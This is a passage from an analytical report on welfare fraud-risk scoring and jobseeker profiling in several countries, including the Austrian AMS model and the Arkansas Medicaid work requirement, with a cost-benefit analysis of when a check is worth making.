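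Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism recommended that the government replace data-driven profiling with random samples or checks on everyone. The commission said that an agency that still wants to profile people should first prove that this is necessary and proportionate, and test whether the effect is discriminatory. DUO is still building a new detection system, and the education minister has promised an independent check before it starts.

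### France, Sweden, Denmark and the UK

Since 2010, France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, has scored the households it pays. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions and reported in 2023 that a low income, unemployment and an address in a poor district all raised a household's score. Those inputs come closer than Rotterdam's to penalising low earnings directly. Families with unstable pay have more to declare and so make more mistakes, and the fund has said it is looking for overpayments of any kind. But its inspectors still spend more time examining poor families than comfortable ones. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

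Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to pick out suspect claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and its partners published an analysis of official data showing that the system disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. A government inspectorate had already criticised the system for unequal treatment in 2018. The agency would not explain how the system worked, saying that cheats would learn to avoid it.

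In the same month Amnesty International published a study of Denmark's benefits payment agency, which had used up to 60 models. One, called "Really Single", was designed to predict whether a person claiming as single had a partner, and to detect unusual living arrangements. Officials checking a benefit for single people have to ask about partners somehow, but rating households by how unusual they are will pick out families in which several generations live together, which are more common among migrants.

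The UK's model for Universal Credit advances has the most open record of the four. In 2024 DWP compared how the model treated different groups and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It told campaigners that it saw no immediate cause for concern, because a caseworker makes every decision. This only partly answers the concern, because the model still affects who has to wait for that decision. The model was still in use in December 2025, when DWP published its transparency record.

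### What the agencies say in reply

The main defence of scoring is that it spares people unnecessary checks. In his 2015 letter the Dutch minister argued that linking files let inspectors check only people they had reason to suspect. Rotterdam's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people this spares. At its 21% error rate, inspectors would need to check 1,000 people at random to find 210 wrong claims. With a model 50% better than random selection, they would need to check about 667, which is 333 fewer. Rotterdam also says that recipients benefit when it discovers a change in their circumstances quickly, because a long delay leaves them with a larger debt.

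The model saves 333 checks, and a better one would save more, but the burden of a score falls on the same people again and again. If the city drew 1,000 names a year at random from 30,000, each person could expect a check about once in thirty years. A young mother in debt who scores high this year will probably be in much the same circumstances next year and score high again. Random checks also do less harm to people who have done nothing wrong, because officials have no reason to start from suspicion. But they are much less efficient when errors are rare, which limits how far the state commission's advice can go.

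The defence of fraud-risk scores is stronger when the alternative is officials choosing for themselves whom to investigate. The "80/20" assumption in the childcare scandal, for instance, was not based on any data.

### The UWV fines

In October 2026 reporters obtained an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the fraud unit of UWV, which pays Dutch unemployment and disability benefits. In the region around Amsterdam and Utrecht, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files and received 74% of the fines (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). If each file concerns one person, they received fines at about 3.6 times the rate of people with Dutch surnames. In the southern district the ratio was more than four.

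No published evidence suggests that a statistical model played any part in this. The analysis concerns the fines, which staff set after an investigation. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) instead describes staff conduct. It reports that a former personnel officer heard from departing colleagues that the unit gave clients with foreign names extra screening, and that an investigator discussing a case said the solution was to throw all Moroccans out of the country. One opposition MP also held UWV's own staff responsible, not a faulty system.

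A 2015 UWV work instruction for detecting sham employment contracts listed the applicant's country of origin as a characteristic staff could select on. UWV says that nobody ever used this item and that it removed it in 2020, but it had only drawn a thin line through the words, which were still legible. In their parliamentary questions, *De berichtgeving over discriminatie bij de afdeling Handhaving van UWV*, Bamenga and Neijenhuis (2026) also asked about pregnancy as a risk characteristic. A written list like this serves much the same purpose as an indicator in SyRI, but officials apply it by hand and leave no score to audit.

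According to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026), UWV maintains that the data and method of the surname analysis are not suitable for drawing conclusions. The objection has some merit, because the analysis may have mixed serious offences with minor ones. But the analysis recommended a follow-up study in December 2025, and UWV did not carry one out. An outside firm is due to finish a broader inquiry by the end of 2026, though EenVandaag's sources inside UWV say it mainly compares offices.

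## What a wrong decision costs and who pays for it

The Dutch benefits department had to recover as much as its extra monitoring cost, and Robodebt's forecast counted only savings. In both schemes, a check looked worthwhile if it brought in more money than it cost. Critics say that such agencies treat claimants as costs. In this calculation, that means the agency counts the harm it does to people whose claims were correct as zero.

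### When a check is worth making

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, b the money the agency recovers if it is, k the cost of a check, and h the harm to a claimant whom the agency checks without cause. Checking a wrong claim gains b − k. Checking a correct one loses k + h. The expected value of a check is therefore

p(b − k) − (1 − p)(k + h) = p(b + h) − (k + h)

and this is above zero when

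p > (k + h) / (b + h).

This reasoning is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) expresses the rule as a threshold, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Here a false positive costs k + h and a false negative costs b − k, which gives the formula above.

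Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency recovers €3,000 from each wrong claim it finds and that each check costs €150. If it ignores harm, it should check anyone whose claim has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If it counts €1,500 of harm for each needless check, the threshold rises to about 37%.

When banks decide whether to stop a suspicious transfer, they leave out the harm a wrong decision does to the customer. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) recommends stopping a transfer when the chance of fraud exceeds the fixed cost of a check divided by the amount. If a check costs less than €100, a bank following this rule would stop a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Customers can change banks if theirs stops them too often, an option benefit claimants generally don't have.

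Applied to benefits, the bank's rule lowers the threshold for checking people who receive more. Two Dutch families each left €100 of their childcare bills unpaid, and the poorer had to repay €9,600 while the richer had to repay €3,330. If a check costs €150, the agency should check the poorer family at a 1.6% chance of error and the richer one at 4.5%. Looking harder where more money is at stake is reasonable, but here the poorer family is checked at about a third of the probability of error because it costs the state more. That comes close to treating economic productivity as a measure of worth, even if nobody intended it. Counting €1,500 of harm raises the thresholds to 15% and 34%, which narrows the relative gap but doesn't close it.

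### A model that covers its costs

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, 5% of them wrong, and a model flags 1,000. If 7.5% of the flagged claims are wrong, the model does 50% better than chance, which is how Rotterdam rated its own model. The other figures are invented.

| | Agency's accounts | With harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| 75 correct flags at €3,000 | +€225,000 | +€225,000 |
| 1,000 checks at €150 | −€150,000 | −€150,000 |
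| 925 false flags at €1,500 | Not counted | −€1,387,500 |
| Result | +€75,000 | −€1,312,500 |

The gain becomes a loss once the average harm to a wrongly flagged person exceeds €81 (€75,000 divided by 925 people). If the average harm were €1,500, the agency would break even only if about 37% of the model's flags were correct, nearly five times the current rate. Reducing the harm from each wrong flag would probably be easier than improving the model that much.

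### What is known about the harm

The British and French evidence on harm comes mostly from complaints and casework, so it shows how checks hurt people but gives no average to put in the formula. The Child Poverty Action Group's briefing for MPs, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), explains that DWP can reduce or stop a family's payments for as long as an investigation lasts. Some families then go months without money before a reconsideration or appeal finds that the decision was wrong. Public Law Project, in its *Written Evidence* on the same bill, warned of significant harm to people a new check would wrongly flag as overpaid. Both groups were lobbying against parts of the bill, though DWP's power to suspend payments is not in dispute.

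*La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by France's public rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, draws on complaints the ombudsman receives. It quotes a description of checks as "asymmetric, opaque, violent, intimidating" and as starting from a strong presumption of guilt. If an agency decides that an error was fraud, it can add a penalty, recover overpayments from further back than the usual two years, refuse to write off the debt and demand larger instalments. A mistaken finding of fraud therefore costs a claimant much more than a check that ends with an apology.

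Compensation schemes also give a rough guide to the cost of a wrong decision. The second Robodebt settlement included a fixed payment of A$1,750, or about €1,000. Negotiators agreed on that figure, and it covers false debts, which are worse than checks. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 is for families whom the state often ruined. So €1,500 is high for a letter asking for payslips but low for a stopped allowance.

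The agency largely decides how much harm, h, each needless check does. The one-day delay typical of DWP's advances model may cost a claimant a few pounds, whereas HMRC suspended Child Benefit before asking any questions. If the agency in the example kept paying while it checked, and each needless check did only €20 of harm, its threshold would be 5.6% and the programme would still have a net gain of €56,500.

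The formula also leaves out people who made honest mistakes and find the check just as frightening. If everyone the agency checks suffers €1,500 of harm, the threshold becomes (k + h) / b, or 55%. But DWP and Rotterdam both point out that claimants build up debts when nobody catches errors.

### Whether recovered money is a gain

When an agency recovers €3,000 from a claimant, economists call it a transfer, because the treasury gains what the claimant loses. If everyone's money counts equally, society has gained nothing and has spent €150 on the recovery.

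If a claimant's gain always cancelled out the state's loss, no check would be justified, and burglary would be harmless whenever the burglar valued the goods as much as the owner did. The usual solution is to exclude gains that people had no right to take. That works for fraud, where the whole €3,000 overpayment can count as a loss. It works less well for a woman who misread a form, spent the money on food and now has to repay it. Recovering her debt upholds the rules that other claimants follow, but her loss should be counted too.

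If half the money recovered in the example comes from honest mistakes and the agency counts that half as a transfer, recoveries fall to €112,500 and the programme loses €37,500, not counting the harm to the 925. An agency can do this calculation only if it records which errors were deliberate, and neither Rotterdam's labels nor SyRI's results include that distinction.

Real recoveries can also be much smaller than €3,000. In April 2026, France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, evaluated the prime d'activité, a benefit that tops up low wages, in a study annexed to a Sénat report. In 2024, local family benefit funds identified 1.8 million non-fraudulent overpayments, which averaged €334, a little under two months of benefit. If a check cost €150, an agency would need a 45% chance of error to justify looking for a debt that size, even if it ignored harm.

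Collecting a debt also costs money. The CNAF, which runs the national network of funds, calculated that collecting a debt below €205 costs more than the debt is worth, but the rules let it write off only debts under €82. When it collects debts between those amounts, it takes money from low-paid workers at a loss to the public. The auditors note that a higher limit would let staff concentrate on larger debts and make some people less wary of claiming. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the CNAF detects only a limited share of the estimated total of fraudulent overpayments, and those it detects are particularly difficult to recover.

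### Whether a euro counts for more in a poor household

Losing €300 may cause a cleaner to miss rent but is only an inconvenience to a surgeon. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that analysts should therefore multiply gains and losses by a weight that rises as income falls, so that each weighted dollar represents the same amount of wellbeing. A companion piece from the same American research organisation (2025) proposes capping the weight at 5 for household incomes of about $14,000 and setting a floor of 0.2 at about $140,000. These figures imply that, between those incomes, halving a household's income multiplies the weight by about 2.6. The proposal limits the weights because economists know little about how much money matters to people outside that range.

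With a weight of 5 on harm, the threshold in the example rises from 37% to 73%.

In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, the law professor and economist Viscusi argues that the US government turned a test of efficiency into a tool for redistribution when it adopted such weights in its 2023 guidance. His objection is strong for the recovered money itself. If €3,000 moves from a household with a weight of 5 to the treasury, the weighted sum shows a loss of €12,000. By that measure, no agency should ever collect a debt from a poor family, and benefits should rise for all such families. That is a decision for parliaments, not for whoever sets the threshold on a fraud model.

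The objection is much weaker for harm. Analysts often value a harm by asking what people would pay to avoid it, and poor people can pay less. Without weights, a month of anxiety therefore counts for less when it happens to a cleaner than when it happens to a surgeon. An agency that wants to avoid ranking people by income should weight the harm or value the same harm at the same amount for everyone.

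British officials are already meant to consider more than money when they appraise public spending. *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for these appraisals, defines social value to include all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, and how these are distributed. HMRC's projection that its travel-data exercise would return £14 for every pound was at most one part of such an appraisal.

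### Deterrence and the case for strict control

The table above leaves out people who are deterred from making false claims because they expect to be caught. Officials often rely on this effect. In *Fraud Penalties and Sanctions* (2011), DWP proposed tougher penalties, calling the existing ones "simply too lenient" and saying that they failed to deter repeat offences, but it was arguing for a policy rather than reporting a measurement.

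Deterrence lowers the effective cost of a check in the formula. If each check prevents wrong claims elsewhere worth d, the threshold becomes (k + h − d) / (b + h). To cancel the €1.31 million loss, the 1,000 checks would have to prevent about 438 wrong claims. The model missed only 425, so even preventing all of them would not be enough unless the effect lasted for several years. With harm of €20 per person, no deterrence would be necessary.

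This model would also be a poor deterrent. It flags 15% of the wrong claims and nearly 10% of the correct ones, so claiming correctly does not much reduce a person's chance of being checked. Checks also can't deter people who don't know they have made a mistake, though they may frighten them out of claiming. According to the auditors' evaluation, fear of having to repay money is one of the most common reasons people give for not claiming the prime d'activité when they know they are entitled to it. Nobody has been able to measure this effect. When an entitled family stops claiming, the agency spends less, and unless somebody checks who left, its accounts look the same as if a fraudulent claimant had stopped.

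There is still a case for strict control, even if some checks recover less money than they cost. Public money is limited, and DWP (2023) said it wanted bank data to find fraud so that taxpayers' money would go to public services and not to fraudsters. A benefits system also needs people to go on paying for it. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, criticises how French agencies carry out checks but accepts that the checks are legitimate. It explains that French social security rests on an implicit contract in which people contribute according to their means and draw according to their needs, and that cheating breaks this contract. In surveys it cites, three quarters of French people think that many recipients are not entitled to their benefits, and nearly 80% think there is too little checking.

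A government that ignored those opinions might have less money for everyone who needs help. This seems a good reason for visible and competent checks, but a weaker reason for checking poor claimants more than other people. A French advisory council attributes about 36% of the social security fraud it has estimated to people insured by the system, 52% to businesses and the self-employed, and 12% to health professionals. The total was €14 billion in 2025, while estimates of tax fraud range from €80 billion to €120 billion. Wrong accusations also damage trust, as the Australian and Dutch governments found.

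### Benefits that people never claim

A pensioner who is entitled to £50 a week and receives nothing is paid the wrong amount, just like one who receives £50 too much. Official fraud and error figures generally leave out the first pensioner. DWP has a separate figure for "unfulfilled eligibility", but it covers only people who already claim. Workplace Journal's *One in 10 pension credit claimants miss out on entitlement* (2025) reports that about 140,000 households on Pension Credit, which tops up low retirement incomes, were missing an average of £700 a year.

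People who never claim lose far more. Take-up of Pension Credit fell from 65% to 62% in the year to March 2024, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). Workplace Journal's *Nearly a million families miss out on £2.6bn in unclaimed pension credit* reports that up to 910,000 families miss out, losing an average of £2,600 a year each. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says on its web page *Income-related benefits* that it cannot currently estimate how many eligible people receive Universal Credit, its largest working-age benefit. It estimates overpayments of the same benefit every year to a tenth of a percentage point. Take-up is harder to measure because the department has no files on people who never applied, but the result is that ministers answer for overpayments and not for unclaimed benefits.

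French statisticians have made more progress in measuring how many eligible households miss out on the revenu de solidarité active (RSA), a minimum income of up to €652 a month for a single person. *Non-recours au RSA* (2026), by the social ministries' statistics office, DREES, linked a household survey to monthly records of wages and benefits for 2021. It found that 940,000 eligible households received the RSA and 560,000 did not, so 37% of eligible households were missing out. Another 180,000 households received it although the method classed them as ineligible. If all of them were in fact eligible, the rate would fall to 33%.

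About €630 million went unclaimed in the last quarter of 2021, or €2.5 billion a year at that pace. The French advisory council estimates fraud across all the benefits the CNAF pays at €3.87 billion. If everyone eligible had claimed, 345,000 poor households would have gained an average of €280 a month, and 58,000 would have risen above the poverty line.

Non-claimants are on average better off than claimants. They are more likely to own their homes and to have degrees. 36% of them stopped being eligible in the following quarter, so some probably saw no point in applying for a few weeks' money. But 41% were entitled to €400 or more a month for each adult-equivalent in the household, which is a lot to give up by choice.

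Agencies can look for people who are missing out on benefits with the same techniques they use to find fraud. Such searches do well under the formula because a message saying "you may be entitled to this" costs little to send, and a false positive wastes a few minutes of someone's time. In one French trial that used data mining to find people missing out on the prime d'activité, 64% of those contacted were eligible, but only 11% went on to receive it. CAF's *Solidarité à la source, un an après* (2026) reports that in a larger campaign in 2025, the CNAF told nearly 100,000 people on housing benefit that they might qualify, and 10,500 of them now receive the money. At the average award of €183 a month, that is about €1.9 million a month. The auditors think telephone calls work better than text messages.

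The CNAF records that €1.9 million as spending and recovered debts as savings. Its agreement with the state sets a target of 60,000 such contacts by the end of the current period, whereas the CAF network carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, since software did 29 million of the checks and some checks uncover money owed to the claimant. The auditors also suggest that, if more people claimed, the government could change the benefit's formula to keep the total budget the same, in which case present recipients would pay for the new ones.

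### Prefilled forms and automatic payment

Since March 2025 France has pre-filled the income section of claims for the RSA and the prime d'activité with data from employers and other agencies. Claimants check the figures every three months, correct them if necessary and confirm. About 6.4 million people now use these forms, and in July 2026 CAF's *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026) announced that first-time applicants, more than a million a year, would get them too.

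Before the change, 60% of the quarterly declarations contained errors. Claimants had to report a figure that was often different from the amount that reached their bank account, and many left out sick pay or pensions. In January 2026, claimants confirmed 96% of forms unchanged. Far fewer forms are probably wrong now, although not all of that 96% were necessarily correct, since tired claimants may confirm a form without checking it.

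The CNAF also had to decide how sure it must be before rejecting claimants' corrections unread. Between March and early June 2025 claimants sent in about 1.1 million. Staff examined 17% of them and rejected 88% of those, usually because the claimant had replaced a correct figure with a wrong one. Rejecting the rest unread would have been right most of the time, but the CNAF accepted 93% of them because rejecting the valid ones would have put people in difficulty, particularly those who work for private households. It estimated that using every claimant's corrections would cost about €25 million a year. It automatically rejects corrections to unemployment benefit figures, however, because more than 99% of them were wrong in the trial. The CNAF was therefore willing to overrule claimants without review when it was 99% sure they were wrong, but not at 88%, whereas Dutch managers stopped the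 allowances of whole groups of parents on a guess of 80%.

Prevention also saved more money than checks had found. The auditors put the reduction in spending on the prime d'activité at €890 million in 2025, compared with a total of €643 million in overpayments of that benefit that the funds identified in 2024. In its audit of the 2025 accounts, the Cour des comptes (2026) cites a CNAF estimate of €1.1 billion for the two benefits together, but warns that the detection of overpayments had worsened overall. The savings came largely from people who used to under-report their income, mostly by mistake. They no longer receive money they were not entitled to, so they no longer have to pay it back after spending it.

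It is too early to say whether prefilled forms have persuaded more people to claim. In *Rapport d'information* (2026), the senators Bazin and Barros note that the last estimate of take-up for the prime d'activité was 70%, for December 2016. They expect prefilled forms to help because they should ease people's fear of debts from honest mistakes.

France still pays benefits only to people who apply. The CNAF told senators that people should be free to refuse a benefit, and that automatic payment would be very difficult because awards depend on the whole household. Employers report wages every month, but nobody reports when a partner moves in. If the state automatically paid €183 a month to a woman who didn't realise that her new partner's wages counted, she could owe nearly €4,400 by the time the two-year limit on recovering honest errors took effect. Even the move to prefilled forms produced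 a burst of debts and back-payments for earlier periods, according to the CAF network's figures on RSA spending.

Automatic payment is safer when the agency already has all the information the award depends on. The Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) lists a winter heating payment that goes automatically to people on certain low-income benefits. The agency already knows who receives those benefits, so there is little for a claimant to get wrong. But anyone who never claimed a qualifying benefit also misses the heating payment.

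## Scoring jobseekers and requiring work

Fraud scores rarely include a claimant's earning power deliberately. Employment services predict it openly, because their task is to get people into work and they have too few advisers and training places for everyone. Some governments also make benefits depend on hours of work and use software to check those hours. Productivity enters these systems as a score or a stated rule, two of the three senses of the charge, so how officials use the information matters most.

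### How the Austrian model worked

Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would score jobseekers on their chance of finding work. The agency had a growing number of jobseekers, a stagnating budget and limited staff. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, explain how their research company built the model. It predicted whether a person would get at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months (short term) and at least 180 days within two years (long term). The AMS then sorted people into three groups.

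| Group | Condition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 66% chance of the short-term outcome | Fewer programmes, since these people would probably find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the money for training and other programmes |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of the long-term outcome | Cheaper measures, with an outside organisation supervising them |

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weights for a person's characteristics and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). The baseline is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who works in services, has no care duties or health impairment, and lives in an area with a favourable labour market. He has worked at least three quarters of the past four years and has not registered with the AMS in that time. His total is 0.10, which gives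 him a 52% chance of the short-term outcome.

The next table shows the published weights of some characteristics for a person who has just registered, and what his chance would be if only one of them changed.

| Characteristic | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
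| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Lives in the least favourable type of area | −0.83 | 33% |

Some of the other weights are surprising. Someone who registered with the AMS in at least three of the past four years gains 1.98, presumably because many such people are seasonal workers whom employers rehire every spring. Someone who took part in an AMS programme loses between 0.21 and 0.57. This probably reflects who gets sent on programmes rather than what the programmes do, but accepting help could still lower a person's next score.

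### Two shop assistants

Suppose Martin and Eva are 35-year-old Austrians who trained as shop assistants through apprenticeships. Each has worked for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment, and lives in a favourable area. Eva has a small child.

| | Martin | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 |
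| One earlier spell on the AMS's books | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Woman | | −0.14 |
| Care duties | | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Chance of the short-term outcome | 71% | 65% |

Martin goes into the high group and Eva into the middle one. He might have a small child too, but the model counted care duties only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying its data showed that care duties had minimal effect on men's job prospects.

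Eva's lower score gives her access to more help, because the AMS planned to spend most on the middle group. Among new cases with a complete employment record, the model put 58% of men and 74% of women in that group. It put 39% of men and 21% of women in the high group, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low one. The minus sign beside "woman" caused much of the public anger, but at this stage it probably moved more women towards training than away from it.

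For people with lower scores, the same weights reduce support. If Eva were 52 and had a health impairment, her total would be −0.63 and her short-term chance 35%. Her placement in the low group would then depend on her long-term chance, and the documentation does not include the weights for that prediction. At 26% she could still get expensive training, but at 24% she would be referred to the outside organisation.

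The small weight for citizenship is also misleading, because the AMS used separate models for young people, migrants and people with gaps in their records. In Vienna, the models put 29% of new cases with fragmented records in the low group and none in the high group. Across the country, they put 4% of new cases with complete records in the low group and 32% in the high group. Time out of work mattered even more. Among people with complete records, 45% were in the low group after a year and 65% after two years.

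The developers found that about 85% of the model's predictions for the low group at the start of a case were correct. With roughly 440,000 new cases a year and 4% in that group, about 2,600 people a year would have been rated low at the start and then found the work the model predicted they would not.

### Did the score send help where it works best?

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) describes the dispute using official documents. The AMS responded to the charge of discrimination by saying that the score captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is partly right, because if employers turn away older applicants, a model that ignored age would overrate them and might put them in the high group, where they would get little help. The AMS also said that it had chosen the cut-offs so that mistakes would mostly end up in the middle group, that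 caseworkers had judged people more pessimistically than the software did, and that people under 25 would get full support whatever their score. Caseworkers would make the final decision and could consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debts and addiction.

The AMS justified spending less on the low group by saying that expensive programmes did not much improve these people's chances. Critics replied that people whom employers already avoided would get less training, fewer of them would find work, and the next version of the model would learn from the result. The AMS had recently dropped a policy of equal spending on men and women, which might have limited the damage. Almost every variable in the model described the jobseeker, although the law allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit.

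Austria's Ombudsman Board said that if the predictions for the low group kept coming true, the AMS's support had not improved those people's prospects. An agency that wants accurate predictions therefore has an interest in its clients doing no better than predicted.

The government also gave different accounts of the model's aim. *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), a leaflet from the labour and social affairs ministry, presents the model as a way to improve support for jobseekers. In a policy paper that Allhutter and colleagues quote, the same ministry expected savings on staff and resources.

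But whether the plan would have worked can't be judged from the score's accuracy or the motive behind it, because predicting who will find work is different from predicting whom a course would help. In the earlier example, Colin was much less likely than Amira to find a job, but the course raised his chance more than hers. To justify spending less on the low group, the AMS needed evidence that programmes helped that group less, which the 85% hit rate does not provide.

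*Algorithmic Profiling*, an economic evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence that programmes were less effective for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle one also did not bring the expected gain in efficiency. The lack of evidence for a difference does not prove that the effects were equal, but the burden of proof was on the AMS because it wanted to cut support for the people who were worst placed to find work without it.

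This result makes the charge of treating productivity as worth stronger here than it was for any of the fraud scores. If a course helps two people equally and the agency gives it to the one with better prospects, the other person gets less because she will probably work less. The plan is still not the clearest case of treating productivity as worth. The model counted days in work and ignored wages, so a future surgeon scored no higher than a future cleaner with the same chance of a job. The AMS also seems to have believed that cheaper support suited the low group better.

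### Five years in court

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when it was due to become compulsory for caseworkers, unless the AMS had a proper legal basis by then. The authority gave two main reasons. The employment service law described the agency's general tasks but did not authorise it to create new information about people by profiling them. Internal guidelines left the decision to caseworkers, but nobody outside the AMS could enforce them, so some decisions might rest on the score alone.

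The AMS won its appeal that December. The Federal Administrative Court held that the law already allowed the AMS to use these data to assess people's chances, and that using software did not change this. In May 2022, *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) still described nationwide use as planned.

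The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which overturned the ruling that December. The EU's Court of Justice had recently held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when rejecting someone. The Austrian court applied the same reasoning to jobseekers, holding that if the score largely determined a person's group, and this significantly affected them, the score was an automated decision even if a caseworker signed off on it. EU data protection law generally forbids such decisions without specific legal authority and safeguards. The court sent the case back because the lower court had never established how much weight caseworkers would give the score.

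The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the judges found that advisers kept full authority and could overrule the score using other information. The authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. The ruling had little practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything it had developed in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival. Kopf said the agency had been vindicated and blamed "public prejudgments" for harming trust in institutions.

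He was right about the law as the court finally applied it. But the case was about who made the decision and under what authority, so the judges did not have to consider whether spending less on people with poor prospects was sensible or fair.

### Profiling in Poland and prediction in Germany

The Austrian judges had to guess how caseworkers would treat a score, but Poland had already used a profiling system. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-guided interview to assign each unemployed person one of three profiles, which limited the kinds of help they could get. A 2015 study by Niklas and colleagues, cited by Allhutter and colleagues, found that staff rarely changed the profile the computer suggested. Counsellors also became more suspicious of people who asked how the system had reached its result. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have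 set out in a statute what data the system used, and the government ended profiling in 2019.

Overworked staff may accept a score to save time or to avoid having to explain why they disagree. The AMS would have asked its caseworkers to discuss the score with each jobseeker and explain any decision to overrule it, during appointments that were already short. The right to overrule the software therefore gives jobseekers little protection unless the agency also gives caseworkers time to use it.

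Research on Germany raises a different doubt, about whether better prediction is worth paying for. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each spell of unemployment would last. They trained the model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells from 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in length, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

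The study measured the system's value as the share of long-term cases an agency would reach by giving extra attention to the jobseekers with the worst predictions. Contacting 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of the long-term cases, and contacting 25% would reach 56%. On those figures, about two thirds of the people contacted at the 25% level would have found work within a year anyway. To reach three quarters of the long-term cases, the agency would have to contact about 40% of all jobseekers.

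An agency can raise V by reaching more people or by improving the model. The researchers compare the two with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = (gain in V from reaching more people) / (gain in V from better prediction)

If the ratio is 3, the agency should prefer to reach more people unless doing so costs more than three times as much as improving the model. In the mathematical model, the ratio is above 1 for most realistic programmes. It falls below 1 mainly when the predictions are almost useless, so that any improvement is large, or when they are nearly perfect. Results from the German data were broadly consistent with this. A small decision tree, four questions deep and short enough to print on one sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the complex model.

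These results assume that extra attention never harms people who don't need it, which is reasonable for an offer of advice but wrong for a fraud check or a penalty. They also measure how many people the agency finds, not whether its help works. Within those limits, they suggest that an employment service with money to spend should usually hire advisers before buying a better model. The German researchers set out to find the people with the worst prospects, whereas the AMS wanted to spend less on them.

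### Arkansas and the 80 hours

A work requirement makes support depend on whether someone works, unlike a score, which estimates whether they will. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first US state to enforce one for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The rule first applied to adults aged 30 to 49 who had gained coverage when the state extended Medicaid to more people without disabilities. They had to report 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activities, unless they were exempt because of illness, care duties or another reason. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the next January.

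The state used its own records to exempt many people automatically. Everyone else had to report through a website, which required an email address and a reference number from a letter. The site shut down every night, and for the first several months people could not report by phone instead. About 18,000 people lost their insurance before the end of the year. A federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019, finding that the government had approved it without properly considering whether people would lose their coverage.

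Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states for a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group subject to the state's Medicaid work requirement, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. They found no significant change in employment compared with the other groups. More than 95% of the people the requirement covered either already met it or should have been exempt, and about a third had not heard of it.

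The survey relied on people's own reports of their work and covered less than a year of the policy, so it could not rule out a small or delayed effect on employment. But if 95% already complied or had a good reason not to, the rule could have pushed at most one person in twenty into work. It mainly separated people who could deal with the reporting from people who could not. A 2020 follow-up study by the same team found that most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court's decision. Of those who had lost insurance, about half reported serious problems with medical debt and 56% had put off care because of cost.

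Reciprocity does not justify this outcome. A warehouse worker who works his required hours but cannot log in to report them has done his share, yet he loses his insurance just like someone who refused to work. People too ill to manage a website were also among those most likely to need an exemption.

### The national requirement from 2027

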